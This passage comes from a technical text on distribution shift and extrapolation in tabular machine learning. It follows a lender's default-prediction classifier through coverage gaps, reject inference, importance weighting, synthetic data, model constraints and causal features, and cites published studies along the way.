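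In the full procedure, the analyst first trains a classifier to estimate which population each case came from, and computes the weights from its probabilities alone. The analyst then uses these weights to train one outcome model on each population, and calculates the difference between the models' predictions for every case. Finally, a shallow decision tree is trained to predict the size of that difference from the features. Its leaves give readable descriptions of the regions with the strongest relation shift.

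Liu and colleagues applied this to a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. It was trained on data from 20,000 Californians, and its accuracy was about ten percentage points lower in Puerto Rico. For XGBoost, the tree identified a region of college-educated people in occupations such as management, finance, law and education. They suspected that language was the missing factor, because English is the main language in California but not in Puerto Rico. Adding English proficiency as a feature reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points. The same feature brought no significant improvement when they moved the classifier from California to South Dakota.

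The researchers also compared two ways of adding 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico. Cases from the identified region improved accuracy more than cases chosen at random from the whole population. They present this as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis. The method requires outcomes from the target population, and the region it identifies depends on the model, since a neural network gave a somewhat different one.

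The lender's next step depends on the diagnosis. After a coverage failure, the lender needs loans from the region missing from its training data, or a justified assumption about that region. After a relation shift, more urban loans would only make the estimate of the urban default rate more precise. The lender would need rural outcomes, or a feature that explains why similar borrowers default at different rates. If neither is available, it shouldn't use the urban classifier for rural applicants.

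A change in the classifier's predictions doesn't show what caused its loss of performance. In TableShift, these changes had a 0.99 correlation with a measure of covariate shift, and Gardner and colleagues suggest, as an exploratory finding, that covariate shift may drive much of the remaining loss. But a fixed classifier gives the same prediction for the same features, so the distribution of its predictions can change only if the inputs change. A recession that doubled every default rate would not change the predictions for the same applicants.

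### Evaluation by region of the input space

Overall results can hide failures in small regions. About five of the roughly 160 high earners in the lender's random test set defaulted. Those five appear in only about 2% of the pairs of defaulters and repayers that determine AUROC, so a classifier could rank them at random and still have a good overall score.

Errors can also cancel out within a region. The logistic regression with income as its only feature predicts about 880 defaults among the 6,200 borrowers who earned less than $60,000. If 866 of them defaulted, it looks well calibrated. Splitting these borrowers by time in the job gives 2,600 with a short time and 3,600 with a long one. The classifier predicts about 369 and 511 defaults, because it gives people with the same income the same risk. If the actual numbers are 520 and 346, it predicts 151 too few defaults in the first group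 and 165 too many in the second.

The lender should therefore report the number of loans, the predicted and actual defaults, and the margin of error for each region listed in its statement of intended inputs. AUROC is useful only in regions with enough defaulters. The report should also include regions without outcomes, such as incomes above $150,000, and mark them as untested.

To find groups of loans with high error rates that nobody thought to list, the lender can train a shallow decision tree to predict the classifier's errors on test loans. Unlike the procedure for relation shift, this needs only one labelled test set, but it doesn't show why the errors occur. The search will sometimes pick out a group whose high error rate is due to chance. Twelve combinations of income, time in the job and region contain loans. If the lender runs a separate 95% test on each and the tests are independent,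 the probability of at least one false alarm is about 46%. The lender can guard against this by searching for high-error groups in one half of the test loans and measuring their error rates in the other half.

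## Collecting, reweighting and generating data to widen coverage

The lender can fill a gap in its training data by making loans there, which is slow and can be expensive. It can also try to get more from its existing records by inferring missing outcomes, reweighting past loans or generating artificial ones. These methods cost less, but the lender can't learn from them whether people who earn $400,000 repay their loans.

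### How many loans to make

If the default rate above $150,000 is near 6%, the lender needs about 2,170 loans to estimate it with a 95% margin of error of ±1 percentage point, or about 540 for ±2 points, based on the sample-size formula given earlier.

Suppose the lender gets 5,000 applicants a year, 5% of whom earn more than $150,000. Even if it lends to all 250, it will need more than two years to make 540 loans and almost nine to make 2,170. It must then wait for the last borrowers to repay or default.

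Most of these borrowers may earn less than $200,000, so their average default rate could be a poor guide to the rate at an income of $400,000. To estimate the rate separately for incomes of $150,000 to $250,000, $250,000 to $350,000 and $350,000 to $500,000, each within ±2 points, the lender needs about 540 loans in each band, or 1,620 in all. It needs fewer if it assumes that risk changes smoothly with income.

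Taking on more applicants at random is an inefficient way to find high earners. Shahbazi and colleagues point out that random sampling doesn't fix the under-representation of a small group, and the lender would need 10,800 applicants to find 540 high earners. It could advertise to high earners directly, but if it recruits them all through a doctors' association, the new records will cover rich doctors and not rich business owners.

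### Choosing which combinations to collect

One new loan can help fill several gaps. For example, a loan to a high earner who lives in a city and recently started their job counts towards both urban high earners and high earners with short tenure. Asudeh and colleagues therefore define the coverage-enhancement problem as finding the smallest set of new records that gives every relevant pattern of up to λ features enough examples. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

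Their method starts by listing every uncovered pattern (one with too few records) that specifies exactly λ features. With λ = 2, the lender's data has four such patterns, which combine an income above $150,000 with short tenure, long tenure, an urban address or a rural address. A greedy algorithm then repeatedly picks the full combination of values that matches the most remaining patterns. It may pick more combinations than the minimum, but at most by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

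The algorithm might first pick high earners with short tenure and an urban address, which covers two of the lender's four patterns, and then high earners with long tenure and a rural address, which covers the other two. With a threshold of 30, the lender needs 30 loans of each kind, or 60 in total, compared with 120 if it filled the four gaps separately.

The drawback is that all the new borrowers with short tenure would be urban and all those with long tenure would be rural. If one group defaulted more often, the lender couldn't tell whether tenure or region was responsible. It can avoid this by making 15 loans in each of the four combinations of tenure and region. Each tenure group and each region would still get 30 loans, and the total would still be 60.

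A domain expert also has to supply rules that stop the algorithm from proposing impossible records, such as a pregnant man. In Asudeh and colleagues' criminal-justice data on 6,889 people, 19 pairs of values had fewer than the required 10 records. The researchers set rules excluding people of unknown marital status and anyone under 20 who was not single. The algorithm then proposed only five kinds of people to add, such as widowed Hispanics between 20 and 40.

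Researchers whose model had done worse than random guessing for Hispanic women tested whether adding records would help. They trained a decision tree on data that included 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 Hispanic women and tested it on 20 others. Accuracy for this group rose as they added women, with gains slowing at around 40, and accuracy across all groups didn't change. With only 20 test cases, the margin of error is about ±22 percentage points, so the experiment is weak evidence for any particular threshold. When the researchers removed two other groups from the training data, accuracy for those groups was 39% and 59%. The harm from a gap therefore depends on how closely the missing people resemble the rest.

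### Active learning guided by combinatorial coverage

In active learning, a program chooses which unlabelled cases someone should label next. Many such programs choose the cases about which the current classifier is least certain. Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, instead give each case a coverage density,

c = m₁ + m₂/2 + m₃/3 + … + m₆/6,

where mₜ is the number of t-way combinations of values that the case contains and the labelled data lack. For a rural applicant with an income of $400,000 and short tenure, the lender's data lack one single value, two pairs and one triple, so c = 1 + 2/2 + 1/3 = 2.33.

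Katragadda and colleagues tested three ways to use this score. A program can pick the cases with the highest density, multiply each case's density by its similarity to other cases, to avoid outliers, or multiply the density by the entropy of the classifier's prediction, which is highest when the classifier is least certain.

The entropy version did best of the three, but it would work badly for the lender. The logistic regression gives the applicant on $400,000 a default probability of 0.012%, which has an entropy of only 0.0012, compared with a maximum of 0.69. Because the classifier is wrongly confident, her score would fall from 2.33 to about 0.003, putting her near the bottom of the list, a problem the unweighted density doesn't have.

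The experiments used six datasets of categorical features and a random forest. Choosing by density alone gave worse results than choosing at random on four of the six. The entropy version gave the best results on one dataset, and an established method gave the best results on three. That method picks the cases on which several classifiers are least certain. The entropy version did better when the researchers reused its chosen cases to train other models. In all eight comparisons where the new model was clearly better than the forest, these cases gave results 0.1% to 6.3% better than randomly chosen ones.

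Five of the six test sets were random samples of the original data, so these results don't show how well the methods improve accuracy on rare inputs. The researchers left continuous features to future work, so the lender would have to divide income into bands first.

### Outcomes missing because of past decisions

Active learning assumes that someone can supply a label on request, but a lender can find out whether an applicant will default only by making the loan. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 issued loans with known outcomes and 337,277 rejected applications in the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender. Repayment outcomes are known for only about 14% of these applications.

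How much this matters depends on how the lender chose which applicants to accept. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical recorded features and 100 of them would default. If the lender accepts 800 at random, it can expect 80 defaults, which gives the correct rate of 10%. Suppose instead that a loan officer meets all 1,000 and rejects 200 who seem unreliable, 80 of whom would have defaulted. Only 20 of the 800 borrowers default, so the recorded default rate is 2.5%.

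Statisticians say that the outcomes are missing at random if acceptance depends only on recorded features, so that

P(accepted | x, y) = P(accepted | x).

The loan officer's decisions violate this condition because they depend on her impressions, which predict default but don't appear in the records. Even when the condition holds, the records contain no outcomes for a group that the lender always rejects.

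Some statistical corrections for decisions like the loan officer's rely on a shadow variable, a recorded feature that helps predict default but has no effect on acceptance once the outcome and the other features are fixed. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, examined two credit-scoring applications and found no usable shadow variable in either. He argues that this was inevitable because a lender that looks for features that predict default will use them to decide whom to accept.

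### Reject inference

Reject inference means assigning outcomes to rejected applicants and adding them to the training data. Researchers can seldom test it properly because they don't know whether those applicants would have repaid. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used unusually good data from Monedo, an online lender that had employed several of them. The data cover 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications for small loans in Spain, each with 2,409 features. They also include 1,967 loans that Monedo made without scoring the applicants. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three consecutive months. Of the ordinary loans, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of the unscored ones.

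Several methods use a model trained on accepted applicants to infer the outcomes of rejected ones. Hard cut-off augmentation labels rejected applicants as bad if their predicted probability of default is above a threshold. Parcelling divides them into bands by predicted probability and labels a share of each band as bad. The analyst can raise this share to allow for hidden risks. The Heckman model instead estimates acceptance and default together.

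Kozodoi and colleagues propose bias-aware self-learning, which labels only some of the rejected applicants. It has four steps:

1. An algorithm that measures how unusual each rejected applicant is compared with the accepted ones removes those who are most different and those who are most similar.
2. A logistic regression scores a random sample of the remaining applicants. The program labels only those with the highest and lowest scores, and adds more bad cases than good ones.
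3. Boosted trees train on the accepted applicants and the newly labelled ones.
4. The program repeats the labelling and training until estimated performance stops improving.

The next table shows how the final classifiers performed on the 1,967 unscored loans. The last column gives the share of bad loans among the applicants each classifier would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

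| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUROC | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cut-off augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman model (two-step) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Bias-aware self-learning would have prevented about 18 bad loans per 1,000 accepted applicants. The researchers describe the potential of reject inference as modest. Five of the nine corrections in their full comparison ranked worse on average than ignoring rejected applicants.

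Their simulations help to explain why. Methods that labelled every rejected applicant made the training data's feature distribution match that of all applicants, but often produced worse classifiers because many of the labels were wrong. Bias-aware self-learning reduced the mismatch by less than 4% but recovered 22% to 36% of the lost performance. The best versions labelled about 3% to 9% of the rejected applicants.

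Reject inference is therefore a poor way to extend the lender's training range. The filter in the first step would probably discard a rejected applicant with an income of $400,000, because her income is so far from those of past borrowers. Without the filter, the logistic regression would extend its straight line to her income and label her a safe borrower, and the boosted trees would then learn from a repayment that never happened.

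### Evaluation with rejected applicants

Missing outcomes also distort the choice between classifiers. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, trained boosted trees with many settings and measured each model's AUROC on accepted applicants and on an unbiased sample. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.01, so choosing the settings that worked best on accepted applicants was little better than choosing at random.

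The 2024 study proposes Bayesian evaluation as a remedy. The evaluator takes a mix of accepted and rejected applicants and gives each rejected one a prior probability of default, usually from an earlier scoring model. A program draws random outcomes from these probabilities, calculates the performance measure, and repeats this until the average of the measure stabilizes.

On Monedo's data, the typical error in the estimated AUROC was 0.123 when the researchers used only accepted applicants and 0.011 with Bayesian evaluation. Using assumed loan terms, they calculate that Bayesian evaluation could raise the return on each dollar lent by up to 5.67 percentage points, compared with up to 2.07 for self-learning. They also report a gain from Bayesian evaluation of $29.27 on an average loan of $375, but 5.67% of $375 is about $21.

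The method depends on accurate prior probabilities. Suppose the lender took these probabilities from the logistic regression for applicants earning $400,000 and then evaluated the same model. The program would draw defaults at a rate of 0.012%, and the model would appear perfectly calibrated whatever the true rate.

*AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, has a similar weakness. It applied a model trained on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones and placed none of them in the low-risk category. The paper treats this as grounds for more confidence in using the model on new kinds of applicants. But it has no repayment outcomes for the 264, so the result shows only that the model matched the earlier decisions, and both could be wrong in the same way.

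### Lending to a random sample

A lender can avoid these problems by accepting some applicants at random, including people it would normally reject. Their outcomes show how often such people default, even if earlier decisions depended on information that was never recorded. The lender can also use these outcomes to test any method of reject inference fairly. Kozodoi and colleagues needed Monedo's 1,967 unscored loans to measure the errors in the other evaluations.

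The main cost is extra defaults, which also harm the borrowers. At the rates in Monedo's data, 1,967 unscored loans include about 1,298 bad ones, 531 more than the same number of ordinary loans. Under the study's assumptions of an average loan of $375, interest of 17.33% and a 50% loss on each default, the extra defaults would cost about $117,000. The same experiment would be far more expensive with larger loans. If the lender made 540 loans of $20,000 to people it normally rejects, 30% defaulted and it lost half of each defaulted loan, it would lose $1.62 million before interest.

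Lending to high earners may cost much less. If 6% of 540 such borrowers defaulted on loans of $20,000, the losses would be about $324,000, and interest from the others might more than cover them. The lender should still choose these borrowers at random from the eligible applicants, because if a loan officer picks the most promising ones, the new records will make high earners look safer than they are.

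Lower loan limits would reduce the losses, but the lender would also learn less. If it lends $20,000 to people who earn $22,000, it will not find out how often they would default on $50,000. It could raise the limit in steps and check the outcomes before each increase.

The lender can give applicants different chances of acceptance. It could accept one in ten of those it would normally reject, record that probability, and count each resulting loan ten times when it estimates the default rate for all applicants.

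### Importance weighting

The same idea can correct for a change in the mix of applicants. Let L(x) be the classifier's average loss on applicants with features x, where loss is any measure of error. Its average loss in use is

Σ p_use(x) · L(x) = Σ p_train(x) · w(x) · L(x), with w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x).

The right-hand side is a weighted average over the training distribution, so the lender can estimate it from past loans and train a classifier to minimise it. The equation requires L(x) to be the same in training and in use, which holds under covariate shift but not under relation shift. It also requires p_train(x) to be positive wherever p_use(x) is.

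Suppose 5% of new applicants earn more than $150,000 and the others fall into the three covered income bands in the proportions 40/40/20.

| Income | Share of past loans | Share of covered applicants | Weight | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $60,000 | 62% | 40% | 0.65 | 14% |
| $60,000 to $100,000 | 30% | 40% | 1.33 | 7% |
| $100,000 to $150,000 | 8% | 20% | 2.5 | 3% |

The weighted default rate is 9%, compared with 11% in the unweighted records. The weighted rate is a better forecast for applicants in the covered bands if default rates within each band have stayed the same.

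Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. Kish's formula for the effective sample size, which Bücker also uses, is (Σw)² / Σw². Here it gives 10,000² / 12,914, or about 7,740. For estimating an average, the 10,000 weighted loans are roughly as informative as 7,740 loans with equal weights.

Reweighting can't correct for the 5% of applicants who earn more than $150,000, because the lender has no past loans to people in that range. Their weight would be 0.05 divided by zero. If r is their unknown default rate, the overall rate is 0.95 × 9% + 0.05 × r, which could be anything from about 8.5% to 13.5%. If the lender gave extra weight to borrowers who earned nearly $150,000, it would only be assuming that people who earn $400,000 default at the same rate.

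The effective sample size doesn't measure this gap. It would still be 7,740 if half of all applicants earned more than $150,000 and the rest were split 40/40/20. The lender should therefore separately report the share of applicants outside the covered bands.

With more features, some weights can become very large. Only four past loans went to rural borrowers with short tenure who earned between $100,000 and $150,000. If such borrowers make up 1% of new applicants, each of those loans gets a weight of about 25, and a single default changes the group's estimated rate from 0 to 25%. The effective sample size is also unreliable when the weights vary a lot. In one of Bücker's simulations with 2 million cases, its theoretical value was 96,000, but three random samples gave 88,000, 110,000 and 18,000.

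Reweighting made little difference on Monedo's data. It raised the AUROC from 0.798 to 0.804 when Kozodoi and colleagues used it for training, and slightly increased the error in the estimated AUROC when they used it for evaluation. They explain that a reweighted training set still contains only accepted applicants.

### Synthetic rows and simulation

A generative model can produce artificial loan records that resemble real ones. If the lender uses it to create records for 1,000 borrowers with incomes of $400,000, the model must also generate their outcomes. A generator that continues the logistic regression's line will probably produce no defaults, while one that follows function B will produce about 300. A classifier trained on these records will learn whichever assumption the generator used.

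Synthetic rows can also make the coverage checks useless. The income band above $150,000 would now hold 1,000 records and pass any reasonable threshold, although the lender still hasn't made any loans in that band. The lender should therefore label synthetic rows, leave them out of its coverage counts and never use them as test data.

Generated rows may be more useful where some real data exist. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Tabular Augmentation via Policy-Guided Diffusion Inpainting* that realistic rows do not reliably improve a classifier. They instead try to generate rows that lower the classifier's loss on held-out data. On seven real datasets with very few training examples, their method raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with other generators. The lender couldn't use this method to improve predictions at $400,000 because it has no real outcomes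 there for measuring the loss.

Even with small samples, generated rows don't always help. *Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples* (2025) evaluates four generators on 13 datasets with boosted trees and includes a tool for deciding whether augmentation is worthwhile. Real rows can also add little if they all come from the original range, as *TabularMath* showed.

*Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026), a review, describes using synthetic data beyond the training support as promising when the generator captures a structure shared by the training and target populations. It adds that theoretical understanding is limited and that researchers still need ways to detect harmful extrapolation.

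Simulation is more reliable when people know the rules that produce the outcome. For example, the lender can calculate an applicant's tax and monthly repayments exactly at an income of $400,000, because tax tables and loan contracts specify them. But to simulate whether the applicant will keep paying after a business failure, the lender must make assumptions about savings, other debts and behaviour, and it has no records of its own at that income to check them against.

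### Data from other sources

Another lender may already have records of high earners. Buying those records is quicker than making new loans, but it can make the classifier less accurate if the two lenders' borrowers or definitions differ.

Suppose the partner sells the lender records of 2,400 loans to people who earned $100,000 to $150,000, of whom 144 (6%) defaulted. In the lender's own records, 24 of 800 such borrowers (3%) defaulted. Pooling the two sets gives a default rate of 5.25% and reduces the standard error from 0.6 to 0.4 percentage points. But if the lender's future applicants resemble its past ones, the pooled estimate is 2.25 points too high.

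The difference might arise because the partner counts a borrower as a defaulter after 30 days without payment, while the lender waits 90. The two lenders may also record the same feature in different ways. *Hidden Tails* describes this problem in the files of a single company, LendingClub. The files give the amount requested for rejected applications, but for issued loans they can give a smaller amount set by the credit department. The credit score is a recorded score for rejected applications and the midpoint of an interval for issued loans. A classifier trained on both files could treat these differences in record-keeping as differences between people.

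The lender should therefore also buy some records below $150,000, where they overlap with its own. It can convert both sets to the same definitions and compare default rates among similar borrowers. In the example, the gap of three percentage points has a 95% margin of about ±2, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the lender can't find the cause, it has little reason to trust the partner's default rate at $400,000. If the rates agree, it can train the classifier with and without the new records and compare the results on its own withheld loans. Agreement below $150,000 would make the partner's data more credible, but the lender would still need some high-income loans of its own to confirm that its applicants behave the same way.

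## Features and model constraints that carry beyond the data

Until the lender has outcomes for people who earn $400,000, it can at least replace its classifier's built-in assumption about them with one that people can examine. It should write down why it believes the new assumption, which part it can test against its records, and how wrong the prediction would be if the assumption were false.

### Ratios

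Suppose an applicant earns $400,000 and asks for $200,000. Both figures are outside the training ranges, and the loan exceeds the limit in the lender's statement of intended inputs, so the lender would first have to revise that statement. But her loan-to-income ratio is 0.5, the same as that of someone who earns $50,000 and borrows $25,000. If the lender trains on loans with ratios from 0.1 to 1.0, excluding the few outside that range, her ratio is well inside the training range.

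The resemblance helps only if risk depends on the ratio and not on income itself. With income x and loan amount a, the assumption is

P(default | x, a) = q(a / x),

so multiplying both figures by the same number leaves the risk unchanged. In its favour, repayments on the two loans take the same share of income. Against it, someone on $400,000 has far more money left after rent and food. The classifier must also use the ratio in place of income. If income remains as a separate feature, the classifier still has to extrapolate from $150,000 to $400,000.

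The lender can test the assumption on borrowers with similar ratios and different incomes. Suppose 600 borrowers with ratios near 0.5 earned $40,000 to $60,000 and 72 of them (12%) defaulted, while 300 earned $80,000 to $100,000 and 21 of them (7%) defaulted. The difference is five percentage points (95% margin about ±3.9), so income matters even when the ratio is the same. Matching rates would have given the assumption some support, but only for incomes up to $100,000. No past loan exceeded $50,000, so nobody with a higher income had a ratio of 0.5.

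In an experiment in *Exactness at Inference*, networks given a well-chosen feature extrapolated to new directions but not to new distances. The target was 1/r², where r is a point's distance from the origin. Networks that used r in place of the point's coordinates had an error of 0.046 in directions absent from training, about the same as on familiar points (0.049). At unseen distances their error was 4.88, twice that of networks that used the coordinates (2.42). Using r made direction irrelevant, but the networks still had to extrapolate to values of r outside the training range.

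Similarly, a valid loan-to-income ratio would let the lender handle new incomes but not new ratios. The applicant who earns $22,000 and wants $50,000 has a ratio of 2.27, far outside the training range. A range check on the ratio flags her application, although separate checks on income and loan amount do not.

### Logarithms

A logistic regression on the logarithm of income assumes that each doubling of income multiplies the odds of default by the same factor, which is 0.45 in the log-income model described earlier. That assumption may be more plausible than a fixed effect per $1,000, because an extra $20,000 matters more to someone earning $20,000 than to someone earning $200,000.

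The lender's records aren't enough to choose between the two models. At $125,000, the midpoint of the withheld range, the original logistic regression predicts a default rate of 2.9% and the log-income model predicts 3.7%. Those rates correspond to about 23 and 30 defaults among the 800 loans, both within the margin of error around the actual 24. Yet at $400,000 the two models' predictions differ by a factor of about 80.

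Logarithms also give the lender a formal test of the ratio assumption. If the log-odds are linear in the logarithms of both features, then

c + b₁·ln a + b₂·ln x = c + b₁·ln(a/x) + (b₁ + b₂)·ln x.

Risk depends on income as well as the ratio unless b₁ + b₂ = 0. With estimates of b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = −1.5, the sum is −1, so among applicants with the same ratio, the odds of default are inversely proportional to income. If an applicant on $50,000 has a 12% risk, one on $400,000 with the same ratio has an eighth of the odds, or a risk of 1.7%, whereas the ratio-only model would predict 12% for both.

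Neither version can represent a change of direction, such as the rise in risk above $150,000 under function B.

### Monotone constraints

A monotone constraint fixes the direction of an effect. The lender might require that, if the other features stay the same, predicted risk never rises with income and never falls with loan size. Boosted-tree programs can enforce this by rejecting splits that reverse the required order and by limiting the values that later splits can take.

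The limits set by the constraint depend on which past borrowers are comparable. An applicant can be no riskier than people who earned less and borrowed more, and no safer than people who earned more and borrowed less. Suppose the default rate was 5% among borrowers who earned about $150,000 and borrowed $20,000, and 18% among those who earned about $22,000 and borrowed $15,000.

| Applicant | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk |
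|---|---|---|
| Earns $400,000, wants $20,000 | 0% | 5% |
| Earns $22,000, wants $50,000 | 18% | 100% |
| Earns $400,000, wants $200,000 | 0% | 100% |

Nobody in the records both earned less and borrowed more than the last applicant, or both earned more and borrowed less, so the constraint provides no information about her.

These limits are more useful in classification than in regression, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. When a numerical outcome has no such bounds, two increasing functions can agree on all the training data and move apart without limit beyond it. *Engression* points out that least-squares and quantile regression cannot extrapolate nonlinear functions by assuming only that they are monotonic.

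Adding the earlier slope limit of 0.1 percentage points per $1,000 narrows the range of possible risks close to the data. For an applicant who earns $170,000 and wants $20,000, the slope limit alone allows a risk of 3% to 7%, and adding the monotone constraint reduces this to 3% to 5%. At $400,000, the slope limit doesn't narrow the range beyond what the monotone constraint already does.

A constraint in the wrong direction does harm. Under function B, a constrained classifier would predict at most 50 defaults per 1,000 applicants earning $400,000, but 300 would occur. The lender would see no sign of the problem in its records, because risk does fall with income up to $150,000.

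### Additive structure

The lender has never made a loan above $15,000 to anyone earning under $30,000, but it has made smaller loans to people in that income range and larger loans to people who earn more. If the effects of income and loan amount are additive, those records are enough to predict the outcome for the missing combination.

Suppose a lender's records show default rates of 8% for borrowers with higher incomes and small loans, 12% for those with higher incomes and large loans, and 18% for those with low incomes and small loans, but include no low-income borrowers with large loans. Among people with higher incomes, a large loan multiplies the odds of default by about 1.57. An additive model of the log-odds applies the same factor to people with low incomes and predicts that 25.6% of those with large loans will default. But if a large loan uses up the only spare money a low earner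 has, the true rate might be 45%. Out of 1,000 such borrowers, 450 would then default instead of the predicted 256. The difference is an interaction of about 0.87 on the log-odds scale, which the existing records could not have revealed.

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove that models of the form f(x) = Σfᵢ(xᵢ) can extrapolate to new combinations of feature values under two conditions. Each feature's own distribution must stay similar between training and use, though the joint distribution may change. The covariance matrix of the features must also be well-conditioned, meaning that the features don't move almost in step. For two standardised features with correlation r, the condition number is (1 + |r|) / (1 − |r|), which is 3 when r = 0.5 and 199 when r = 0.99. At r = 0.99, it is hard to tell from the data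 which of the two features affects the outcome.

Each xᵢ can also be a group of features. For example, the lender could let income and region interact if their joint distribution stays roughly the same, but not income and loan amount, because their joint distribution changes. The theorem also doesn't help with an income of $400,000, where the income function itself is unknown. Dong and Ma describe their assumptions as stylized.

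To use such a result for classification, the lender must decide on which scale the risks add. Adding probabilities instead of log-odds would give 18% + 4% = 22% for the missing combination, and both methods fit the three observed groups perfectly.

If the lender also limits the slope of each component, it can bound the additive model's predictions. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), which applies this approach to pre-trial risk assessment, shows that the uncertainty then depends on how far the input is from the data on each feature separately. The applicant who earns $22,000 and wants $50,000 is close to past borrowers on both features, so her bounds are narrow even though the combination is new. However, those bounds are misleading if income and loan amount interact.

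*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) proves a related result for classification, in which the missing combination includes the class itself. For example, the lender might have records of urban defaulters, urban repayers and rural repayers, but no rural defaulters. The method assumes that region and outcome make separate, additive contributions to an energy function, which determines how probable each set of other features is. It can then reach any combination in what the paper calls the discrete affine hull of the training combinations. Rural defaulters qualify here, because

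rural defaulter = rural repayer + urban defaulter − urban repayer

when each attribute is coded as a set of zeros and ones. With only urban defaulters and rural repayers in the records, this would be impossible. The paper proves that its guarantee can't extend beyond the hull.

### Noise that enters before the nonlinear function

In ordinary regression, noise η enters after the nonlinear function, so Y = g(X) + η. Outcomes at an income of 150 (in thousands of dollars) then scatter around g(150) and contain no information about g at higher incomes. *Engression* is a method for the case where noise enters first:

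Y = g(X + η).

Suppose the lender wants to predict monthly spending, which is a function g of actual income, but the application form records income with some error. Someone who reports 150 but earns 180 spends g(180), so the records contain some information about spending at that income. If g is strictly increasing, the α-quantile of spending among people who report income x is g(x + q_α), where q_α is the α-quantile of the error (actual minus reported income). The highest spenders among people who report 150 therefore show how g continues above 150. A regression that estimates only average spending loses this information.

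Engression trains a network to generate outcomes from x and random noise. It minimises the average of

|Y − Ŷ| − ½|Ŷ − Ŷ′|,

where Y is the observed outcome and Ŷ and Ŷ′ are two independently generated outcomes for the same x. The first term rewards outcomes close to the real ones, and the second prevents the network from producing the same value every time. The average is lowest when the generated distribution matches the true one.

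Larger noise helps because it reaches farther beyond the data. If the reporting error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, the largest error among the 40 borrowers near the top of the range will be around 30. Their spending therefore gives information about g up to an income of about 180. An income of 400 is almost 17 standard deviations above 150, so predictions there depend on further assumptions about the shape of g. If the noise is added after g is applied, engression defaults to a linear fit, which is reasonable but has no support from the data.

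The argument doesn't carry over to default and repayment. The theory assumes continuous distributions, although the software accepts discrete outcomes. A yes/no outcome at income x has only one unknown, the default probability, so there are no upper quantiles to examine. Suppose a borrower defaults whenever x + η < t, for some threshold t. Then

p(x) = F(t − x),

where F is the cumulative distribution of the noise. Incomes from 20 to 150 determine F only between t − 150 and t − 20, and the applicant on $400,000 requires F(t − 400). If the lender assumes that the noise has a logistic distribution, the result is logistic regression, with the same straight line and the same difficulty. The lender could apply engression to a continuous outcome, such as the amount in arrears, but it would have to defend the assumption about the noise for that outcome.

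*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* extends the method to data in which only one feature at a time is nonzero. The model is

Y = Σⱼ fⱼ(Xⱼ) + Σₖ gₖ(βₖᵀX + hₖ(ε)),

where ε is standard normal noise, the functions fⱼ describe separate effects and the functions gₖ describe interactions.

The noise can reveal an interaction. The models e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) − 1 + ε and e^(x₁ + x₂ + ε) have the same median whenever x₁ or x₂ is zero, but when both are 1, the medians are 4.4 and 7.4. In the training data, the spread of outcomes is constant in the first model and grows with the level in the second, which a method that compares whole distributions can detect. However, the spread could also grow because large outcomes are harder to measure, and then the method could infer an interaction that doesn't exist.

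The proof requires the sum of the interaction terms to be strictly monotone in ε. Each interaction must involve at least two features, and no two may involve the same set of features. Even then, the result covers only new combinations of values that were each seen in training. The neural-network software doesn't enforce all of these conditions. The researchers tested it only on regression tasks, using synthetic data, drug combinations and settings for training algorithms, and report that it predicted unseen combinations better than engression and ordinary networks.

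### Causal features

Another proposal is to train only on features that cause the outcome, because causes may keep their effect when other associations change. For example, a missed payment on another debt may predict default without causing it. A classifier that uses this feature could fail if other lenders change how they report missed payments.

If the data include all the direct causes of the outcome and the way they produce it stays fixed, then in theory a predictor based on those causes minimises the largest error that arbitrary changes to the features could produce. Another predictor may do better when the change is mild.

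In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the proposal on 16 classification tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They labelled a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The broader set of arguably causal features also includes those with a plausible but less certain effect on the outcome and those that could both affect the outcome and be affected by it. Anti-causal features are consequences of the outcome. The next table gives the number of features of each kind in five of the tasks.

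| Task | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking, while high blood pressure was anti-causal. Obesity was only arguably causal, because diabetes treatment can also increase weight.

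Nastl and Hardt tuned each method for 50 trials on each set of features and chose the best model by its accuracy on validation data from the training groups. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were more accurate than those with only causal features, both on familiar groups and on new ones. The gap between accuracy on familiar groups and on new ones was no smaller for the causal models. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy on new groups. Special causal training methods did no better than ordinary methods restricted to causal features. The results held when the researchers moved single features from one category to another.

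Nastl and Hardt don't think this refutes the theory. Some causes are probably missing from the tables, and in their synthetic experiments causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. The study is a good reason for the lender not to discard predictive features just because they aren't causes. It is less informative about incomes of $400,000, because its tests compare groups such as regions and schools and don't extend the range of one important feature. Income may well be a cause of default, but the lender can't work out the default rate at $400,000 from that alone.

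### Flexible and structural models of ship fuel

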